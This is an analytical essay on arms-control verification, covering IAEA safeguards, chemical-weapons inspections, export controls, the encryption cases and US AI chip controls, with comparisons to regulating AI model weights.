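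Material accounting missed Iraq's hidden enrichment work because inspectors were checking the material that Iraq had declared, and the hidden work did not depend on taking any of it. Their routine visits covered only agreed points in declared plants, not other buildings nearby. The agency could make "special inspections" elsewhere, after consulting the state, when the information it had was inadequate, but it had hardly ever used this power. Carlson and colleagues add that the agency had no specific location to ask to inspect and no procedures for finding a wholly undeclared programme.

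Specialists describe the lesson as the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the government declared it to be, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. Before 1991 the agency had become competent at testing correctness but had mostly taken completeness on trust. The Iraqi case weakens the argument for safeguards as a precedent, because a war revealed the programme when inspections had not. It also supports that argument somewhat, because Iraq had to build so much in secret. A reliable check on civilian plants pushes a government towards a large, slow and expensive programme of its own, which foreign intelligence services then have years to notice, although they underestimated Iraq's.

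### The Additional Protocol

In response, the IAEA began asking for plans of new plants earlier and taking environmental samples at declared sites, both of which its existing powers allowed. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles that often remain even after cleaning, so a laboratory can identify the kind of material processed at a site from a cloth wiped across a surface there. To do more, the agency needed new legal authority, which states grant by signing the Additional Protocol.

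The Protocol first widens what a state must declare. Within 180 days, the state must describe every building on any site that contains a declared nuclear plant and provide a map. It must also report uranium mines, some kinds of nuclear waste, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge rotors, even if no nuclear material ever enters them. The Protocol covers places like an Iranian workshop that secretly made centrifuge parts.

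It then gives inspectors "complementary access", on terms that depend on the location. At a declared nuclear site, they may visit any building to check that nothing is hidden there. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours, or less in exceptional cases, is enough if they are already at the site for another inspection. This rule was a direct response to Tuwaitha. At a factory that makes centrifuge parts, inspectors can ask to enter only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. Hirsch reads this exception as covering only a conflict with something as basic as a state's constitution.

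The agency may also specify a place that the state never declared, but its powers there are modest. It usually has to let the state explain itself first. Its inspectors can then take environmental samples there, and they may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. If the state cannot admit them, they may have to take samples from an adjacent site. Hirsch is explicit that the Protocol does not allow snap inspections of any place the agency chooses, although news reports often say it does. He does not consider the Protocol highly intrusive, but he thinks it makes a secret programme more expensive and much more likely to be discovered.

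States can protect secrets through managed access. Plant staff may cover equipment or switch off computer screens before inspectors arrive, as long as the inspectors can still satisfy themselves that the site contains no undeclared nuclear work. The Protocol makes rejecting inspectors a little harder, since the agency may assume that a state accepts a new inspector unless it objects within three months. It also forbids "mechanistic or systematic" use of complementary access, so inspectors cannot work through every address on the list. Sampling air or soil across a whole region could reveal activities that nobody had reason to suspect, but the agency's Board must approve the method before the agency uses it.

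With a Protocol in force, the agency can try to determine whether a state has hidden nuclear work, which it could not do in Iraq. If it has studied everything it knows about the state and found no sign of such work, it may conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. Without a Protocol, it draws that conclusion only about declared material. According to a 2023 report by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had reached the wider conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating 60 others with a Protocol. Another 45 had comprehensive agreements but no Protocol. The wider conclusion rests on the absence of warning signs, and a well-hidden programme might give none. A state benefits from it because the agency can then reduce some routine inspections.

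The system is small for what it covers. NEI Magazine reported that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. These include India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards apply only to particular facilities and materials, and the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, which choose what to offer for safeguards. By the mid-2020s roughly 140 states had a Protocol in force. In the early 2020s the agency made more than 2,000 inspections a year with a few hundred inspectors, far too few to monitor a population. Its regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year, less than many large cities spend on their police.

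### Inspectors in the United States

The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept these checks, but the United States lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian plants and signed its own Protocol in 1998. It did so partly for diplomatic reasons. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain had resisted tougher rules that would burden their nuclear industries but not America's, and according to Hirsch, President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the measures at home.

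The Senate approved the Protocol in 2004, and Congress passed an implementing law in 2006. The law follows *Camara* and *Barlow's* to reconcile international inspection with the Fourth Amendment. The owner of a site receives written notice and may consent to the visit. If the owner refuses, federal officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. American companies therefore have much the same protection with international inspectors as with federal safety inspectors.

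The government kept far stronger protection for itself. In the *Findings* that open the law in the U.S. Code, Congress described American participation as "completely voluntary" and declared that the United States would not disclose or allow inspections of sites, activities or information of direct national security significance. In 2002 the American ambassador had told the IAEA that only the United States would decide when this exclusion applied, and that it intended to make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion. Linton Brooks, who then ran the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, assured senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception". Congress can also block the addition of new sites to the American declaration.

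The law shows that a constitutional democracy can let international inspectors onto private property without giving up judicial warrants. But the United States had little practical experience with international inspections. Hirsch counted only 18 IAEA inspections in the country between 1980 and 2004, although the government had made more than 250 facilities eligible. All the inspections after 1993 took place at the government's request.

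### The Saudi agreement

The Protocol remains voluntary for other states too, and the United States negotiated a civil nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia without it, which the US Energy Department announced on 22 July 2026. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that the deal could lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom and that some members of Congress feared a regional arms race. Enrichment is the most contentious part because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

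In most American agreements of this type, the United States expects its partner to adopt the Protocol. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says the two governments arranged separate safeguards that cover only installations under the deal. Any enrichment would have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense.

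In November, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* gave details of the inspection text, which the IAEA's Board had yet to approve. Saudi Arabia would admit inspectors to any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. It would enrich uranium and reprocess fuel only on such sites. The notice periods are the same as the Protocol's, but the access covers far fewer places. Inspectors could enter a suspicious building beside a declared plant, which they could not do at Tuwaitha. They would have no new right to take samples at a secret plant elsewhere in the country, and Iraq hid most of its programme at such plants. The agency would have to use a special inspection there, and it would need to know where to look.

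Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the terms "very satisfactory" for this agreement, but accepted that the Protocol gives more access and hoped that Saudi Arabia might adopt it later. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program* had quoted him as saying that Riyadh was preparing to grant additional powers. Grossi has a stake in the matter, because he is running for UN secretary-general and cannot win if the United States vetoes him. But Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, lends him some independent support by taking a kinder view of the text sent to Congress than the early criticism had suggested.

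The case for the deal is that it gives the United States decades of influence over a programme that Saudi Arabia wants anyway, and gives inspectors more access than the kingdom's basic agreement does. Its critics have the better argument on hidden sites, where the Protocol matters most. Other countries may ask for the same terms, and a voluntary standard is hard to maintain once its main sponsor has waived it for a valued partner. On 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, although the new Congress could still obstruct it. President Trump has also insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition.

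## Chemical weapons inspections: access to factories without giving away their secrets

Thousands of companies handle chemicals that could go into a weapon, whereas few handle plutonium. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make foams and hard plastics. Banning all such chemicals would shut down much of the chemical industry, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them only when they are intended for weapons. To check compliance, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit factories whose owners have trade secrets to protect.

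### A ban without a list, and lists for the inspectors

The treaty treats any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. As Bertha (2021) explains in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this "general purpose criterion" lets the ban keep up with new science. In February 2026, for example, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on any of the treaty's lists. The OPCW's director-general replied that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people, and repeated this in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

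Inspectors cannot check what every poisonous substance in every factory is for, so the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how much peaceful use each one has. A company that handles more than a certain amount of a listed chemical in a year reports it to its government, which declares the site to the OPCW. Inspectors may visit sites that handle more than a second, usually higher, amount. The treaty also covers plants that make large quantities of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons fairly easily.

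| Group | Example | Declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Sites open to inspection | Visited in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g | Any declared facility | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol (inks, mustard gas) | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 (3%) |
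| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde (resins) | 200 tonnes, or 30 with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

The ban covers more chemicals than the lists do. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were always illegal as weapons, but states did not have to declare them until June 2020, when an amendment prompted by an attempted murder in England in 2018 added them to Schedule 1. Bertha notes that unlisted chemicals with weapons potential remain largely outside routine inspections. Software may widen this gap. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), its advisers on AI noted that synthesis-planning programs could find routes that avoid the scheduled ingredients. They also thought that making toxic chemicals still takes considerable human expertise, which limits the immediate risk.

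### How many plants the inspectors reach

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, at about 4 per cent of the 5,072 sites open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). It did 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but the pandemic cut the number to about 80 in 2020 and 2021. India (2025) noted that only 210 were planned for 2026, and urged a return to 241 in 2027.

Inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals. At the 2024 rate, they would visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years and a plant in the "other" group about once in 32 years. Bertha would like more visits to that last group because small multipurpose plants are the easiest to convert. All industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, fewer than the nuclear rules would allow for one large reprocessing plant.

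Because inspectors make so few visits, the system relies heavily on accurate declarations. Governments report their trade in scheduled chemicals, and the OPCW compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. Of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to declare, 567 (70 per cent) did not match. Most of the mismatches are probably bookkeeping errors, but a real diversion would be hard to pick out among so many.

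### A routine inspection from the manager's side

Suppose a company near Manchester uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. The UK National Authority (UKNA), which handles the treaty, tells such companies what to expect in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

The manager gets a phone call at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive. A plant in the Schedule 3 or "other" group would get five days. Two to four inspectors fly in, all of whom the British government has accepted in advance. Officials check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list and take the team to the plant within 12 hours of landing. Two civil servants and an adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with the inspectors throughout, partly to help the company protect its secrets.

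The inspectors know very little about the plant when they arrive, so the manager first briefs them on the site's layout, its products and anything commercially sensitive. The briefing usually takes an hour but may last three. After a short tour, the inspectors propose where to go and in what order, and everyone discusses and agrees the plan. They then visit areas such as control rooms, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment. They also check first-aid rooms and the medicines in them, presumably because a plant that secretly made nerve agents would need antidotes. They may watch staff take stock, but they do not operate anything themselves.

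Much of the inspectors' work is accounting. They add up three years of purchases, production, sales, waste and losses to see whether any of the chemical is missing, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. They need invoices and delivery notes to do this, so they see who the company's customers are. A Schedule 2 inspection can take up to 96 hours, with another 24 for the report.

Inspectors seldom take samples, and did so at six of the 200 sites in 2024. The plant's own staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyse it on the spot. A good instrument could reveal a company's whole recipe, so the OPCW can use "blinded" software that reports only whether chemicals relevant to the treaty are present. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, describes this software in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). However,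 the software will also miss a new poison that nobody has added to its database.

Like a nuclear plant, the company may also use managed access, for example by letting inspectors pick one filing cabinet out of many. UKNA advises companies to do this sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. The inspectors work in a room that they lock and seal, and before they leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives. Leaking what they learned is a crime in Britain. The OPCW's record on secrecy seems good, though the evidence is old and comes from the organisation itself. In 2002 it recorded three minor breaches of its procedures, none of which disclosed anything confidential. It still does not name one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons, because that country asked it not to.

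Before the inspectors leave, the manager reads a draft of their findings, can dispute them, and agrees how secret the report should be. The inspectors grade any problems they find. For the mildest, they ask the company to correct details, such as an address, in its next declaration. A middle grade covers serious omissions, such as an undeclared plant. The worst is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not account for all the chemicals or could not see enough to rule out forbidden production. A British company that causes one by keeping poor records or blocking access risks prosecution. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no uncertainties, 11 middle-grade problems, and 108 requests for better information.

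These inspections intrude quite a lot on companies but barely on anyone else. They show that declared plants mostly do what their owners declared. It is harder to tell from the results whether a government is making nerve gas, because it would be foolish to do so in a declared plant.

### The challenge inspection by the clock

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which the accused state has no right to refuse. Under the nuclear Additional Protocol, by contrast, inspectors at an undeclared site may be limited to taking environmental samples.

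The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the 41 governments on its Executive Council. It must name the site and the rule it thinks the other state is breaking, and give the information behind its suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, so a government that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection. In his chapter on challenge inspections in Thakur and Haru's book, the international lawyer Masahiko Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

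The timetable comes from the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Each time in the table is a deadline, counted in hours from when the team lands.

| Hour | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours before landing | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
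| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The state has brought the team to one of the two boundaries |
| 108 | The state lets the team in, whether or not they have agreed on a boundary |

A state that uses all the time allowed therefore has five days' warning. It has less for sites it has already declared for scheduled chemicals, where the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours and goes in after a briefing of at most three hours.

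While they wait at the boundary, the inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the site. They also watch the exits and may look inside departing lorries. They may not search people or private cars, which protects the workers but could allow someone to take a hard disk or a small flask off the site.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours and can work day and night. It must start with the least intrusive methods that will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state can protect secrets through managed access, including by limiting chemical analysis to scheduled substances and their traces. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from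 the door. The accusing state may send an observer, who can telephone its embassy throughout. The team's first report is due within 72 hours of its return, and the final one within 30 days of the inspection.

Five days is long enough for a suspected state to move finished weapons, especially since the state itself watches the exits until the inspectors arrive. Asada calls this self-monitoring utterly meaningless if the state wants to hide something. But arms control experts he cites think traces of a chemical agent would remain in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. At a production plant, the delay therefore probably matters less than whether managed access lets inspectors reach the right vessel.

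### Why no state has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper written for a UN conference. Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people who followed the negotiations expected three or four requests a year.

The threat of inspection may have deterred some governments from cheating, but that doesn't fully explain why states haven't requested inspections, because they have openly accused each other of cheating and still not asked. At a conference in 2003, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, and it also named Sudan, but it didn't request an inspection of either country. No state requested one when Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. Britain has argued that the threat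 deters cheating only if states request inspections fairly often.

Political risk explains more of the reluctance to request challenge inspections. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state can make one in return. Iran responded to an accusation in 2003 by accusing the United States of violating the treaty. The accuser also has to hand over information that may expose its spies, and it may need the other country's goodwill on something else. India has objected to making challenge inspections routine, comparing them to entering another person's house. The treaty also lets a state ask another to clarify something doubtful, and Mathews reports that several governments have done so. These quieter methods may have made some challenge inspections unnecessary.

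Asada also suspects that governments are afraid an inspection would find nothing. If inspectors missed a hidden programme, the accused state would appear innocent, and the accuser would find it harder to justify acting alone. He sees a sign of this fear in the negotiations, where the United States strongly opposed letting the OPCW's member states rule on whether a violation had occurred. This is an inference about motives, and governments rarely admit to such fears. But his explanation fits the accusations of 2003 better than deterrence does, since a government already sure of its case has little to gain from an inspection and could lose a lot.

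Both problems get worse with time. Bertha notes that the longer states leave the procedure unused, the more the press and other governments will expect of the first case. The OPCW's staff cannot start the procedure themselves. When other states alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the director-general told the Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The IAEA, by contrast, can call for a special inspection itself, so no government has to make the accusation.

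In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections that any state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries opposed the idea because it was too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors into their factories. Asada suggests that a state could now request an inspection of a friendly state over a technical question, to make requests seem more ordinary. The OPCW makes about 200 routine visits a year with little controversy, probably in part because they don't involve accusing anyone.

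### The American exemptions

The United States put the treaty into domestic law through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act bans chemical weapons under federal criminal law and gives American companies and the government several protections that are not in the treaty.

Inspectors first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, as under *Camara* and *Barlow's*, or a criminal warrant, and therefore probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The act also bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. It allows a company to sue the federal government for damages if an international inspector harms it, for example by leaking a trade secret. The president may refuse any inspection that he or she thinks may threaten national security.

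The damages clause would do no harm if every country copied it. It may help, because a company that can recover its losses has less reason to resist inspection.

Warrants for routine inspections are nearly as harmless, as long as judges issue them quickly. The criminal warrant could cause more trouble, because a foreign government's suspicion may rest on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge, and legal arguments use up time. Under the treaty, a challenged state must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on searches and property, but it may not use those duties to hide a violation. Asada is unsure how much that condition would achieve in practice. In a country without independent courts, the government could arrange for a judge to refuse the warrant. Japan's law may help inspectors even less, because it punishes refusal with a fine,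 which an owner can simply pay.

The rule on samples would seriously damage inspections if other countries adopted it. It matters little in routine inspections, where analysis normally takes place on site. In a disputed case, however, the OPCW wants trusted laboratories to test the evidence independently of each other, as two did with samples from Ukraine in 2024. At the end of that year, it had approved laboratories for environmental samples in only 25 countries. If all 193 parties refused to let samples leave the country, inspectors in 168 of them could not use an approved laboratory. In the other 25, the suspected state's own scientists might be testing the evidence against it.

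The president's power to refuse inspections is the worst of these exemptions. The United States accepts nuclear inspections voluntarily, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention it has the same duties as every other party, so Asada concludes that using this power against a challenge inspection would break the treaty. Any government with a secret weapons plant could truthfully claim that an inspection threatens its national security. No president has had to decide whether to use the power, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection. The exemption may still have had an effect, because Iran's complaints in 2003 included the American laws on the treaty.

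### A chemical weapons charge over a burned thumb

The 1998 act copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word, and like the treaty it set no minimum amount. That definition came before the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had learned that her close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and put them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually saw the powder and avoided it. Her only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water.

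The local police did little, but postal inspectors set up cameras and filmed Bond at the mailbox. Federal prosecutors then charged her with stealing mail and, under the 1998 act, with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said that states normally deal with local assaults, and that the Court would not read the act to cover such crimes unless Congress had clearly said so. He wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Justice Scalia thought that the act plainly did cover Bond, but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

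International inspectors played no part in the case. The treaty's ban applies to everyone, but its monitoring starts at quantities that only laboratories and factories handle. The authorities caught Bond through a victim's complaints and a camera aimed at one house. A ban defined by purpose can thus cover a whole population without anyone monitoring it. But prosecutors may stretch such a ban to cases its drafters never had in mind, as they did here until the Supreme Court stopped them. Roberts did not define the act's exact limits, but he gave assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering as examples of what prosecutors had properly used it for.

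## Export controls: licences for goods, knowledge and computer chips

Iraq bought much of the equipment for its secret enrichment programme from Western companies, and the IAEA had no authority over the sales. Export controls try to stop a weapons programme earlier, while it still needs to buy machine tools, special steel or computers. Officials can review a sale without entering anyone's premises. But the controls also cover knowledge, and governments have used them to restrict what people publish and whom they teach.

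### From a shared list to a national licence

A country achieves little by refusing to sell a machine if another country sells it instead, so the main producers agree on lists of what to restrict. CoCom kept such lists for sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Companies could still lie to their own governments. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines accurate enough to make quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. Western governments found out from a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal.

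The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 members sell listed nuclear equipment only to buyers who accept safeguards, and after the discoveries in Iraq they added a second list of dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and other dual-use goods, is looser than CoCom was. Its members agree on the lists by consensus, tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, and decide for themselves whether to license a sale. Russia is a member and can block additions, so several Western governments have put newer technologies, such as quantum computers, on their own national lists.

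An American exporter first looks up its product on the Commerce Department's list, where each entry gives technical thresholds and the reasons for control. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence, and most goods need none for most countries. An exporter that does need one names the buyer, the final user and the intended use in its application, which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can all review. The Commerce Department can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. It handled about 40,000 applications a year in the early 2020s.

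No list can include every ordinary item, such as a pump, that a weapons programme might need. Catch-all rules therefore require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that they are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles, or if the government has told it so. American rules count deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Exporters therefore have to do much of the investigating themselves. The Commerce Department publishes "red flags" for them to look for, such as a customer who turns down installation and training, or a shipping agent named as the final user. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send most American goods.

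Officials sometimes visit the buyer before approving the sale, or after delivery to see whether the machine is where it should be. American officials made a little over a thousand of these end-use checks a year in the early 2020s. The checks require the host government's permission, and China has often delayed them. For several years, one American officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

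For most companies, export licensing is much less intrusive than a chemical inspection, because officials see documents about particular sales and seldom see the factory. The system is correspondingly weak after the sale, because it depends on the buyer's honesty and very few visits.

### Teaching a foreigner as an export

American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a drawing can count as a release. A company in Texas might need a licence before showing an Iranian engineer on its staff a design that her American colleague can read freely. The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees. They also exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so they don't cover most university teaching.

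The exceptions have limits. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, under the stricter rules for military technology. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Employers can also apply export rules too strictly. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's allegation that the company had discriminated against non-citizens in its export checks.

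In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, even if no American product was involved, and some engineers left their jobs in China. The same rules exempted deemed exports from the main licence requirement for AI chips, so American companies did not need licences to share the controlled technology with many of their foreign staff.

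A deemed-export rule treats the engineer in Texas differently because of her nationality, even if nobody suspects her of anything. In that respect it is harsher on an individual than anything the nuclear or chemical inspectors do, although it doesn't require anyone to watch her.

### The encryption dispute

The longest fight to control knowledge was over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could usually export it only with keys of about 40 bits, which allow roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days using idle office computers.

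American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI worried about criminals using encryption at home. Americans could lawfully use any encryption inside the country, so export rules were the government's main legal means of influencing what companies built. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the version with encryption weak enough to export to everybody.

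In 1993 the Clinton administration offered an alternative called the Clipper chip. It encrypted a phone call with an 80-bit key and sent a copy of that key with the call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two government agencies would each hold half of the second key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen. Buying the chip was voluntary, but the administration hoped to make it the standard by ordering it for government phones and letting companies export it.

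Clipper would have built a means of listening into millions of private phones and relied on legal rules to limit its use. Bostrom's freedom tag is a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of respondents opposed Clipper. The same year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat it by sending a fake in place of the locked copy. The only check on the copy was 16 bits long, so a computer could find a fake that passed after about 65,000 tries. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones, and the administration gave up the chip within a few years.

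In the 1990s, strong encryption spread as software. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and somebody soon put it on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years for exporting a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which the government did not try to stop. The government also told another engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code.

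Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code like his was speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Requiring permission before speech is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The judges particularly objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

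Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held in his case that source code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". It added that a national security interest could still outweigh the right to publish if the government showed that the harm was real.

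Neither case ended in a final ruling against the controls. The court in *Bernstein* withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code online if they notified the government.

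The lawsuits probably hastened this, but officials had other reasons to loosen the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anybody. Online shopping also depended on encryption. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that took 56 hours to break a 56-bit key, the next strength officials had been willing to allow.

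In 2015, after the policy had ended, security researchers found that about a third of encrypted websites still accepted the weak export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

### What encryption implies for published model weights

A law requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise the same objection as in *Bernstein*, that officials would decide in advance what people may publish. Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by setting a clear technical threshold, a short deadline and quick access to a judge.

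Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Programmers read source code to learn how its author approached a problem, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers that way. The *Bernstein* majority left open whether the First Amendment protects code that only machines can read. In 2001 another appeals court, ruling on a program that unlocked DVDs, accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A judge could reason the same way about weights. Publishers would reply that scientists study published weights and build on them, so banning publication restricts research as well as use. I do not expect the encryption cases to settle the question for either side, so a government that wants to restrict the publication of weights should plan for years of litigation.

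A control on model weights has to work at the developer, before the weights are published. Nobody could recall the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy once it was on the internet. In 2013 the State Department ordered a group in Texas to take down its plans for a printable pistol, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

Controlling the publication of AI model weights would be easier than controlling encryption was. A student could write the encryption program Snuffle alone, whereas training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so officials would have only a few developers to deal with. The harms also differ. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and weakening it exposed ordinary people to thieves. Published weights have many good uses, but they also give an attacker the model's full abilities and the chance to remove its safeguards.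 The two cases are most alike in the availability of foreign alternatives. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models, so an American ban would do little to limit access to models no better than theirs.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and lists of suppliers to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. From about 1987 he and his partners also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges.

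The network avoided the controls by spreading its work across many countries. It bought dual-use parts and materials in Europe, named false end users, and shipped through Dubai, where officials asked few questions. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge components for it under a contract worth about $3.4 million, and the factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive export control law until 2010.

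Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan for decades and eventually recruited people inside the network. In October 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. By then the network had been selling for about 16 years. Licensing made its purchases slower and more expensive, but licensing officers never saw the whole scheme because each application covered one part, one buyer and one plausible use.

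### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, by reliably tracking where the chips are. American policy has aimed more narrowly to keep the best chips from China.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both their speed and the rate at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with versions for China that were just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange limit and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The new limit was a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100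 has a TPP of about 15,800, because it does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The department also extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.

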